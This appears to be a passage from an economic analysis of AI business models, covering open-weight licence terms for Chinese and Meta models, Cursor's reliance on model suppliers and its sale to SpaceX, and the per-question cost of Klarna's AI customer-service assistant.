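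Patience argues that Meta makes no money directly from either model, because it has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Wonder, and Muse Spark Open will satisfy many of the buyers Meta needs for Wonder. That may be too harsh, since Meta sells Muse models through its own API. But Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 only once it had a better model to keep closed, which suggests that its openness depends on what it has to sell. The principle in Zuckerberg's essay does not seem to extend to Meta's best work.

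### What the licences require of hosts

Z.ai used to publish its GLM models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. In August 2026 it used the MIT licence again for GLM-5.3-Flash, but gave the larger GLM-5.3 a separate licence. Its text is almost the same as MIT's but adds one condition, which *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes in full.

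The condition covers any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, or has an affiliate that does, if the whole group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses GLM-5.3, or any model derived from it, for any commercial purpose. Z.ai may "reasonably" decide the scope and method of the review.

noze's *GLM-5.3* explains what counts as Model as a Service: giving others access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. Building the model into a finished product does not count, and neither does passing requests on to another host.

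All of a group's revenue counts, so Amazon's online shop helps put its cloud business over the limit. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are also over it. Specialist hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI are far below it. As Brand and Lambert note, the licence does not define "affiliates", so a small host with a very large shareholder cannot be sure whether that shareholder's revenue counts.

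The clause doesn't entitle Z.ai to a fee, but a review that applies only to the richest hosts makes more sense as a way to get them to negotiate than as a security measure. A small host can offer hackers the same abilities and probably has fewer people watching for abuse. The clause's stated purpose is security, though, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already delayed the weights because the model was good at finding ways to break into software.

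Under Moonshot AI's K3 licence, published in July 2026, a company that sells model access and has group revenue above $20 million in any twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Internal use and use through Moonshot's certified partners are exempt. The licence for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2, only required large commercial users to display the model's name, as Willison (2026) describes.

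| Model | Who needs permission | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Get a licence that Meta may refuse |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts with over $10 billion in yearly revenue | Pass Z.ai's security review |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Muse Glimmer | Nobody | Keep the legal notices |

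Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 on their clouds, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. The talks were at an early stage in August. Moonshot has reportedly signed similar deals with smaller cloud companies, and one of them, Chinasoft International, has confirmed its agreement, according to Outlook Business.

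In the $100 example, a host charges the application builder $3 per task and spends $2 on compute. If the host owed the developer 30% of its revenue, it would have to charge about $4.30 to keep $3 after the fee. The builder would still pay less than half of the closed model's $10, and the developer, which previously got nothing, would receive $1.30. But if an equally good model were available without a fee, the host could not raise its price. The developer's 30% would then take 90 cents of the host's $1 margin, and most hosts would drop the model.

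Such a fee could be more profitable for Moonshot than its own sales. Moonshot would not pay for computing when Azure sold K3, so it would keep nearly all of its 30 cents per dollar. The list prices that Zhang and colleagues compared implied a gross margin of 19% on Moonshot's own API.

### What developers of open models earn

Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan, or about $142 million, five times as much as a year earlier. Z.ai's API and open platform brought in 86.5% of that revenue, up from 26.3% in 2025. Until then, Z.ai had earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers, a business that is harder to protect from competitors when the weights are free.

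Serving customers used up most of Z.ai's API revenue. The API business had a gross margin of 24.6%, according to Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI*, compared with Anthropic's 85% for the same half-year. Z.ai also spent $317 million on research and development, more than twice its total revenue, and lost about $308 million.

Z.ai would still have lost money if it had kept GLM closed. With Anthropic's margin on the same API sales, it would have earned about $74 million more, enough to cut its loss by a quarter. But it would have struggled to charge enough to reach that margin while DeepSeek and Alibaba gave away competing models. With a closed model, it might also have had far fewer users, as Moonshot did with its first Kimi.

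MiniMax also publishes weights and listed in Hong Kong in January. Its first-half revenue was $116.6 million and its adjusted loss more than doubled, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. DeepSeek and Moonshot are harder to judge. iFeng's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026) gives annualised figures for both in August without giving a source.

| Developer | Revenue | Share from API | Evidence |
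|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million in six months | 86.5% | Company accounts |
| MiniMax | $116.6 million in six months | – | Company results, via The Standard |
| DeepSeek | $400–500 million a year | About 90% | iFeng, unsourced |
| Moonshot | $200–300 million a year | Over 70% | iFeng, unsourced |

The claim that DeepSeek gets nine tenths of its revenue from its API is plausible, because its chatbot is free. But iFeng's figures for Z.ai don't match the company's accounts, so its figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot are best read as rough guesses. iFeng reports that Z.ai has annualised revenue of about $1 billion, all from the API and coding subscriptions. Z.ai's accounts show a pace of less than $300 million a year for the first half, with 13.5% from other sources. Rapid growth over the summer could explain part of the difference.

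Even so, these companies are tiny beside their American competitors. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 115 times Z.ai's.

### Charging for a model that others can host

Z.ai sells access to its models even though other companies can run most of them without paying it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied how hosts compete, using records from AI Ping, a service that routes customers' requests to different hosts. The data cover October to December 2025 and come mostly from China. Of 29 hosts, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models.

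Most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models, but they differed much more in quality. Some were slow to respond in fewer than 0.3% of cases, others in nearly 5%. Some reported failed requests as successes, which can break a customer's software. In 77% of AI Ping's default routing settings, customers had put performance ahead of cost.

A developer can therefore charge for running its model well, although Li and colleagues found that developers were not always the fastest. They also found that prices cluster, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically charged 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host. Both can be true if one or two hosts charge far less than the developer and the rest stay close to its price.

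Hosts may also keep their prices close to Z.ai's because they have little room to cut them. A host with the same costs as Z.ai would lose money on any discount of more than about 25%. Where the developer's markup is larger, careful buyers can avoid it. For one of Alibaba's Qwen models, AI Ping's routing cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests by 38% compared with the official price. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits from demand for such a service, and they did not check whether the cheaper answers were as good.

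Developers also sell access to a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot offered K3 only on its own platform for eleven days before publishing the weights, and Z.ai had a similar head start with GLM-5.3. Muse Spark 1.2 had existed for at least nine weeks when Meta released the open version. These delays matter when a leading model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks. As with OpenAI's first API, delaying release for safety also gives the developer a period without competitors.

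The customers who arrive in that period may stay. Li and colleagues found that people kept using older versions of models after newer ones came out, perhaps because they had already tested their software with the older versions. Z.ai also sells a subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan. Z.ai, which then called itself Knowledge Atlas in English, reported more than 242,000 paying developers in its results for 2025, and raised the plan's price by 30% in February 2026. It could raise the price even though its models' weights were free to download, because few programmers want to run a large model themselves.

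### Who earns from an open model, and whether it is still open

Users probably gain the most from an open model, through low prices. Most of what they do pay goes to whoever runs the model, and then to the owners of chips and data centres. Z.ai kept about 25 cents of each dollar of API sales before paying for research. When another host makes the sale, the developer gets nothing unless its licence requires payment.

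Companies with another business to support are better placed, since a cloud company can earn from an open model's popularity in ways that a pure developer can't. iFeng puts Alibaba's annualised revenue from AI-related cloud products at $5.2 billion, more than ten times its estimate for DeepSeek, though that figure is also unsourced and covers much more than Qwen. Meta earns little from hosting and relies on gains outside model sales, such as cheaper inference and weaker rivals.

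Anyone can download K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open, so all three are open models in the sense used here. Their new licences are not open source by the usual definition, which does not let a licensor restrict who may use the software or for what. noze says the same of GLM-5.3 but adds that for any company of normal size the licence works just like the MIT licence. Tunguz is more critical and calls the new arrangement "open until you scale".

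How the money is divided depends mostly on whether hosts can still compete without the developer's consent. All but a few giants can do so with GLM-5.3. Customers who buy everything through Amazon or Microsoft may have to wait for the model, but dozens of smaller companies can hold the price down. With K3, nearly every serious host needs Moonshot's agreement, because $20 million is a very low limit for a cloud company. If they all owe 30%, Moonshot can keep the price well above cost, much as a closed developer does with its API.

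Customers who run K3 themselves avoid the fee, but few have the hardware to do so. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, too much for the two desktop computers that can hold Muse Spark Open.

The agreements also make hosted access easier for governments to block. Previously, a US host could download a Chinese model and sell access without dealing with its developer, and Interconnected cites a former US official who doubts that courts would let the government forbid this. A contract with Moonshot, however, is a transaction with a Chinese company, which sanctions could prohibit. American customers could then suddenly lose hosted access to K3, a risk usually associated with closed models.

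## Cursor: a customer that competes with its model suppliers

Cursor, an American program for writing code with AI, also uses Moonshot's open models. It grew by buying access to closed models, chiefly Anthropic's. When its suppliers launched their own coding tools, Cursor trained a cheaper model, starting from Moonshot's weights. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so Cursor's owner now competes with the developers whose models Cursor sells.

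### Growth on purchased models

Michael Truell and three fellow MIT students founded Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in 2022 and released the editor in March 2023. It improved on VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, and sent users' requests to models that other companies ran. By the end of 2025, Cursor had millions of users, and its revenue had grown tenfold in less than a year, according to *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, 鲍's history of the company for a Chinese financial site.

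| Date | Cursor's annualised revenue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Sacra |
| February 2026 | About $2 billion | Amplifying |
| June 2026 | $2.7 billion to $4 billion | 鲍; Amplifying, citing Forbes |

The first figure comes from Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* and the second from Amplifying, a site that follows coding tools. The June estimates differ too much to show how fast Cursor was growing by then.

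Much of this money went to model suppliers. Cursor's gross margin was negative for a long time, which means it spent more on serving customers than they paid. One employee told reporters that Cursor supplied 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue at one early point.

A leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus gives firmer figures but doesn't name the customers. According to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, or about $550 million apiece. Investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

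If that guess is right, Cursor paid Anthropic roughly as much as it received from all its customers. Its annualised revenue rose about tenfold during 2025, to $1.2 billion, so its actual revenue for the year was probably between $450 million and $700 million. It also had to pay OpenAI, Google and its own staff. Investors covered the difference, so in effect some of their money passed through Cursor to Anthropic and then to the owners of data centres.

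Cursor tried to close the gap in June 2025 by changing its $20 monthly plan. The plan had included 500 requests to leading models, or 4 cents of revenue per request. That could cover a short answer, but an AI agent that reads and edits many files can use several dollars' worth of tokens on one job. Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of usage at the models' API prices. Some customers used up their allowance within days and got unexpected charges. In July, Truell apologised and offered refunds.

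The new plan moved the risk of long jobs from Cursor to its customers. It resembles the token budgets in a pricing model by Bergemann and colleagues, who find similar plans at Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. But tokens cost a model developer a fraction of their list price, while Cursor was reselling them for about what it paid. The change could therefore reduce Cursor's losses without giving it much profit.

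### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. It runs in a terminal, a window where programmers type commands, and can carry out a whole programming job instead of suggesting the next few lines. According to 鲍, Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's management that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product.

By February 2026 Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor. OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, had reached $1 billion in January. Programmers posted on social media that they were cancelling Cursor and switching to Claude Code. A Cursor employee said that Cursor and Anthropic needed each other, even though Anthropic had launched a rival product.

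Anthropic's control of the model only partly explains this success. Sacra also points to a change in how programmers worked, from accepting suggestions inside an editor to handing whole tasks to an agent. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, made handing over whole tasks much more practical. Cursor could buy the same model, but it had built its business around the editor. An independent company with a good terminal tool might have taken many of the same customers.

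### Composer and the sale to SpaceX

On 5 January 2026, Truell called an urgent all-staff meeting and said that Cursor had to develop its own AI model. As a result, Cursor built Composer, a family of coding models, by further training Moonshot's open Kimi model. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, which was released in May.

That percentage understates how much the open weights helped. Training a language model from scratch takes a huge amount of text and computing before the model can do anything useful. Cursor skipped that stage, so it could spend its money on the coding help its customers wanted. Cursor engineer Lucas Garza said developers liked Composer for its low price and quick answers, particularly as AI bills began to strain their budgets.

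Cursor still needed computers to train Composer, and SpaceX had them. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to work together, and SpaceX got the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the joint work (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*, 2026). Days after its stock market debut in June, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor and pay in shares (Nusca, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026). The purchase closed on 14 August.

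Cursor's owners did very well from the sale. Investors had valued the company at almost $30 billion at the end of 2025, and it had been discussing a new round at $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Some investors had also doubted that it could go public without first getting its costs under control. After the sale, Cursor no longer had to prove that it could earn a profit while buying from competitors. The buyer was the computing supplier that Cursor had relied on to reduce its dependence on model suppliers.

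### OpenAI announces a cut-off and withdraws it

Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. According to the press report that OpenAI linked to, the xAI violation involved distillation.

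OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor within a limited period after a change of ownership. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about two and a half months, but said Cursor would not get any new models in the meantime, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access, although some accounts, including Tunguz's, say it did. When 12 November came, OpenAI extended access to existing models while the companies negotiated. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and added the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according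 to *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026).

Cursor kept OpenAI's old models throughout but apparently could not include Astra in its own plans for the first months after its release. The delay hurts Cursor because models lose their value so quickly. Users could still use Astra in the editor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, but they would then pay OpenAI directly at standard prices.

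OpenAI had a plausible reason for its decision. Every answer from an OpenAI model inside Cursor now passes through a company that trains a competing model, and OpenAI cannot see what that company stores. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because Codex competes with Cursor. The new agreement suggests the worry about misuse was at least partly sincere, since OpenAI accepted stricter protections and kept supplying a competitor. But the undisclosed price may have mattered as much as the protections.

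### Windsurf in 2025

Anthropic had already treated another coding editor more harshly. In June 2025, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

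OpenAI's purchase fell through. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues in July, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic then restored access.

| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Buyer that worried the supplier | OpenAI | SpaceX |
| Notice | Less than five days | About 11 weeks |
| What the builder lost | Most direct access to Claude | New models only |
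| How it ended | Access returned under a different owner | New contract with the same owner |

In both cases the supplier acted because a competitor was buying its customer. An independent builder therefore seems fairly safe from a sudden refusal, but the risk may lower its price when its founders want to sell. A model developer that buys a coding editor has to assume that the editor could lose access to rivals' models, and will offer less if users value those models. SpaceX paid twice Cursor's valuation of a few months earlier, so the risk did not prevent a high price in that case.

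### Four levers over an application builder

A developer that sells access to a closed model can put pressure on an application builder by setting the price, using new models in its own products first, prohibiting the builder by contract from developing competing models, or refusing to sell it access.

Price matters most when the model developer sells a competing application. Suppose a programmer uses $100 of Claude tokens a month at list prices. Serving them costs Anthropic about $15, based on its margin in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic sells the same usage through a Claude Code subscription for $60, it still makes $45, but Cursor, paying list prices for the tokens, would lose $40 by matching it. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. When SpaceX got its option, Tunguz similarly noted that reliance on suppliers with competing products put pressure on Cursor's margins.

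In this example, though, Anthropic would earn $85 from the same programmer if they stayed with Cursor and Cursor paid the list price. Anthropic gains from undercutting Cursor only if the programmer might otherwise use less Claude, perhaps because Cursor steers work to Composer or a Google model. Every step Cursor takes to depend less on Anthropic therefore gives Anthropic more reason to compete with it.

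Early access can help a developer even if it releases each model to everybody on the same day. Its own engineers know months ahead what the model will do well, and they can design their product around it. The developer can also train the model to work with that product's particular tools. When OpenAI kept Astra from Cursor, it went further and gave Codex a head start over one competitor. (Withholding a model from every buyer raises different questions.)

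Contract terms limit how far a builder can go in replacing its supplier. The usual ban on training competing models meant Cursor could not train Composer on Claude's best answers. Since Claude Code came out, Anthropic's ban on competing products could also cover Cursor itself. Anthropic has kept supplying Cursor anyway, presumably because the two have an individual contract or because enforcing the clause would cost Anthropic too much revenue.

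Refusing to supply a customer does the most damage, but the supplier also loses the sales. OpenAI had little to lose because its models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to Tunguz's summary of Cursor's response to the notice. Even if Cursor spent all of a $4 billion annual revenue on models, 5% of that would be $200 million, or 0.4% of OpenAI's sales. OpenAI's small share of the traffic also made its threat weaker than it looked. Anthropic would have done far more harm to Cursor by refusing, but would have given up far more money.

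Within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that his company, by contrast, planned to provide more computing for Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, and Fried reports that its planned monthly payments have more than doubled since SpaceX filed for its IPO. Anthropic and SpaceX can each hurt the other by ending a contract, which makes both less likely to do so.

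Open weights weaken these levers to different degrees.

| Lever | If the model's weights are public |
|---|---|
| Price | Other hosts can undercut the developer, unless the licence makes them pay a fee |
| Early access | The developer can still use the model first, but only until it publishes |
| Ban on competing models | Gone under a standard open-source licence |
| Refusal to supply | Gone for published versions, but the developer can keep the next one closed |

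The protection also depends on who owns the company building on the model. SpaceX sells access to Grok and is far above the $20 million revenue limit in Moonshot's K3 licence. Cursor could build on the older Kimi model without asking Moonshot, but as part of SpaceX it would probably need permission to base a new Composer on K3, though it keeps the weights it already has.

### What the law offers a builder

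European rules on switching between cloud providers would not have stopped OpenAI from cutting off Cursor. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the rules protect customers that want to leave a supplier, but not customers whose supplier drops them.

Competition law offers Cursor a little more protection. American law generally lets a company choose its customers. EU law can require a dominant company to supply a competitor, but courts have usually required that the competitor have no real substitute for the product. Cursor could offer Claude, Google's models, Grok and Composer, so it would have struggled to meet that test against OpenAI. Its case would be stronger if one developer had a model that programmers could not do without.

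Competition authorities have mostly spoken in general terms. In July 2024 the US, EU and UK authorities warned in a joint statement that AI companies with market power might use exclusionary tactics, and listed fair dealing among the principles they would follow. They did not say when a developer may refuse to sell access to a model. Cursor negotiated its new agreement, but builders with less to offer have little to rely on except their contracts.

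### Who learns from the users

An application builder sees how users respond to a model's answers, which the model's supplier does not. When Cursor sends a request to Claude, Anthropic sees the prompt and the answer, but Cursor also sees whether the programmer accepts the suggestion, deletes it or rewrites half of it. Millions of these decisions show which answers are useful, and Cursor can use them to train a model to produce more useful answers.

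Cursor has used this information to train Tab, its own small model for predicting a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, it said it frequently retrained Tab on users' reactions to its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are Cursor's own figures for a narrow task, but they suggest the data have commercial value.

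The supplier could often work out what happened to its previous answer, because an agent sends it the current state of the code with each new request. But this record is incomplete, and the supplier may not be allowed to train on it. Claude Code and Codex let Anthropic and OpenAI see directly how programmers use a model, which is a reason to run such products even at a low profit.

Contracts limit which customer data AI companies can train on. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train on customers' content, and OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer agrees. Companies that use Cursor can turn on a privacy mode that stops it from training on their code. Many large buyers also require suppliers to delete all their data once a request has been answered. Tunguz describes these buyers as increasingly wary of sending their intellectual property in prompts. The most useful training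 data therefore come mainly from individuals and small firms that accept the standard settings, while the biggest customers' code is largely unavailable for training.

The ban on training competing models adds a further difficulty. If a programmer rejects Claude's suggestion and types something better, the record of the exchange contains both Claude's output and the programmer's own code. A builder that trains on this record can argue that it is learning from its users and not from Claude, while the supplier can argue that the builder is using Claude's answers to train a competitor. The two would find it much harder to agree after a company like SpaceX bought the builder.

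SpaceX clearly wanted the data. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) lists Cursor's usage records and coding data among the benefits of the deal, along with its engineers and growing customer base. According to 鲍, Musk posted that recent versions of Grok had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor data. His post was partly promotion, and the computing power and staff SpaceX was adding may also have contributed to the improvement. But if he was right, part of the $60 billion paid for data Cursor had collected while reselling other developers' models.

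In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a builder that learns from using a model becomes less likely to leave that model's developer. The opposite happened with Cursor, because what it learned about programmers was just as useful with another model and helped it train its own. A low price that attracts heavy use can therefore create a competitor, particularly when the builder can start from an open model. Open weights do not give the developer access to users' reactions either, because whoever runs the application keeps them.

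### Can builders simply switch?

Still, Cursor prospered. It grew from nothing to billions in revenue without owning a leading model, and its shareholders sold it for $60 billion. It offered models from several developers, so if one made it a bad offer, the others had a chance to win more of its business. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* reports that Truell said after OpenAI's notice that Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years. Cursor was right to do so for most of that time.

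In July 2026 Cursor also made switching between models part of its product by launching Cursor Router, which chooses a model for each request. According to Simplify, a job site that summarises company news, the router saved three heavy users 30–50% compared with sending everything to Claude Opus 4.8. The sample is small and favourable, but the mechanism is sound. The router sends easy requests to a cheap model, so the supplier of the expensive one is paid only for hard requests.

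This reply works well against OpenAI and less well against Anthropic. A builder needs only an afternoon to replace a model that handles 5% of its traffic. In 2025 Cursor could not have dropped Claude without losing many programmers who came for it, and Cursor's negative margin suggests that it bargained with little success. Anthropic now depends less on Cursor, since no single customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

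The $60 billion price is also weaker evidence than it seems. SpaceX paid in its own newly listed shares and wanted Cursor partly to improve Grok. The price shows that a builder's users and data can be worth a great deal to a developer, but not that a builder can make a lasting profit on purchased access, because Cursor sold itself before that could be tested.

Public weights for Claude would have changed Cursor's costs more than its competitive position. If Cursor did pay Anthropic $550 million in 2025, and other hosts had charged 20% of Anthropic's price for Claude, switching to them would have cut its bill to about $110 million. That $440 million saving would have made Cursor's gross margin positive, and Anthropic would have lost nearly a tenth of its revenue for the year.

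Cursor would probably not have kept the money for long. Every other coding editor would have had the same cheap model, and a new company would have needed much less funding to enter the market. Cursor was already selling usage below cost, which suggests that competition was strong enough for most of the savings to go to programmers and their employers. Cursor's shareholders might have ended up with a less valuable company, because an AI developer with a weak model could have used Claude's weights instead of paying $60 billion for Cursor's customers and their data.

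## Klarna: who keeps the wages saved in customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is an employer rather than a software seller like Cursor. It built its own customer-service assistant on OpenAI's models, so no application builder takes a share. Klarna has also published an unusual number of figures on the assistant's savings, which makes it possible to trace the money from the model to the wage bill.

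### What Klarna says the assistant saved

The assistant went live in early 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a case study for prospective customers, lists its first-month results. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

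All of these figures come from Klarna, as do the later ones.

| Date | Agents whose work the assistant does | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 | $40 million expected in 2024 |
| March 2025, in the filing for Klarna's IPO | More than 800 | $39 million in 2024 |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million |
| February 2026 | 800 | – |

The Information called the savings in the filing "pitifully small" for a company with $2.9 billion of expenses. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave the $60 million figure, Customer Experience Dive reported. If that figure is annual, savings rose by half after 2024. If it is the total since launch, the assistant saved about $21 million in the first nine months of 2025, a slower pace than in 2024.

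Siemiatkowski explained the original estimate in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna buys customer-service work from outsourcing companies rather than employing the agents itself. The number of agents it needed had fallen from about 3,000 on average to a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for these suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

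The assistant therefore handled two thirds of the chats but did less than a quarter of the agents' work, which suggests that it answered mostly easy questions. To match it, 700 agents working 160 hours a month would have to finish a chat every three minutes, while the remaining 2,300 agents had about 19 minutes per chat. The 19-minute figure is too high if those agents also answered phone calls and emails, but the gap is wide enough that the assistant probably still had the easier questions.

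### The return to hiring

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost in organising customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna would hire people again so that customers could always reach a human. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents at that point. They chose their own hours and worked from anywhere in Sweden, for pay starting at 400 kronor, or about $41. (The period is not given, but an hour seems likeliest.)

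This does not prove that the assistant failed, though many people took it that way. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still did not replace employees who left. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped that freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna still used through outside suppliers. That would change who the human agents work for, and perhaps make them better at the job, but the assistant would still handle the chats it had taken over from them.

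The admission is harder to reconcile with Klarna's claim, in its report for the first quarter of 2025, that customer satisfaction had not dropped. Both could be true if satisfaction differed between easy and hard questions and the average did not show it. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the help pages accurately and passed him to a person quickly. He described it as a filter in front of customer support. Such a filter helps a customer who wants to know when a payment is due, but adds a step for one with a disputed refund.

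Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and had lost experienced staff by laying off its agents. But Siemiatkowski told CBS News that none of the roughly 800 people Klarna laid off in 2022 were customer-service agents. Still, some of the outsourced agents who stopped working on Klarna's account probably took useful knowledge with them.

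### What the accounts show

Klarna's accounts have a line for "customer service and operations", which includes more than the cost of customer service agents. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Klarna's IPO filing, as reported by Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology. The later figures come from Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

| Period | Customer service and operations | Share of revenue |
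|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | About 15% |
| 2023 | $240 million | – |
| 2024 | $203 million | About 7% |
| First half of 2025 | $102 million | 6.7% |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million | 5.5% |

Fintech Takes noticed that the cost fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by only $37 million in 2024, so Klarna was evidently already saving money by other means. Finextra reports Klarna's claim that customer-service costs per transaction have fallen by 40% since the first quarter of 2023, but this has the same problem because it counts from a year before the launch.

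Costs have risen since then, but Klarna's business has also grown, so the increase does not show that the assistant stopped saving money. The value of purchases through Klarna was 18% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Customer service and operations cost 15.8 cents per $100 of purchases, down from 16.3 cents. The cost per active customer rose slightly, from 46 to 48 cents for the quarter. Exchange rates may account for some of that rise, but the large efficiency gains seem to have come before 2025.

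### The cost of one answered question

Based on Klarna's own numbers, the human work that the assistant replaced cost roughly $1.50 per conversation, given a saving of $40 million a year and 2.3 million conversations a month. The cost was low because the questions were easy. At the same cost per agent, about $57,000 a year, each chat left to people cost around $9.50.

An employer without Klarna's engineers would buy the service from a software vendor. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each question its AI agent, Fin, resolves.

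The cost of the tokens depends on the length of the conversation. If the model answers four messages, each time reading 5,000 tokens of instructions, help pages and earlier messages and writing 250, it uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices for Sonnet 5.5, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the conversation costs 5 cents. If the model resolves two out of three conversations, the cost per resolved conversation is 7.5 cents.

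An open model would cost about 1 cent per resolved question at the 87% discount that Demirer and colleagues measured in December 2025. MiniMax M2.5's output price in spring 2026 was 88% below Sonnet 5.5's, so the discount still looks about right.

| Who or what answers an easy question | Cost per resolved question |
|---|---|
| Outsourced human agent | About $1.50 |
| Vendor charging by result (Fin) | $0.99 |
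| Tokens from a closed model | 7.5 cents |
| Tokens from an open model | 1 cent |

The next table divides the $1.50 among the parties. It assumes that the closed model's developer spends 15% of what it receives on computing, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026.

| Who receives the $1.50 | Vendor, closed model | Vendor, open model | Employer's own assistant, closed model | Employer's own assistant, open model |
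|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 51 cents (34%) | 51 cents (34%) | $1.43 (95%) | $1.49 (99%) |
| Vendor | 92 cents (61%) | 98 cents (65%) | – | – |
| Developer | 6 cents (4%) | 0 | 6 cents (4%) | 0 |
| Host and compute suppliers | 1 cent (1%) | 1 cent (1%) | 1 cent (1%) | 1 cent (1%) |

If competition forced the vendor to pass on its savings from using an open model, the price would drop to about 93 cents and the employer's share would rise to 38%. For this kind of work, the employer gains far more from building its own assistant than from using open weights.

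The vendor also has to pay its staff out of the 92 cents, including those who connect Fin to each customer's systems. Klarna's 95% leaves out the same kind of cost, which Klarna can spread over 27.6 million conversations a year. A shop that gets 2,000 questions a month would pay more for a single engineer than for all of its customer service.

The token count is the weakest assumption. An assistant that looks up orders, checks the rules and issues refunds might use ten times as many tokens. The closed model would then cost 75 cents per resolved question, and an open model about 10 cents. A vendor charging $0.99 would keep 24 cents with the closed model and about 89 cents with the open one, so it would have a strong reason to switch.

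### Charging by result

A customer that pays by the token pays for failed conversations as well as successful ones. If it pays per result instead, the seller bears the cost of failure and so has a reason to improve the product. The customer can also compare the price directly with what a person would cost.

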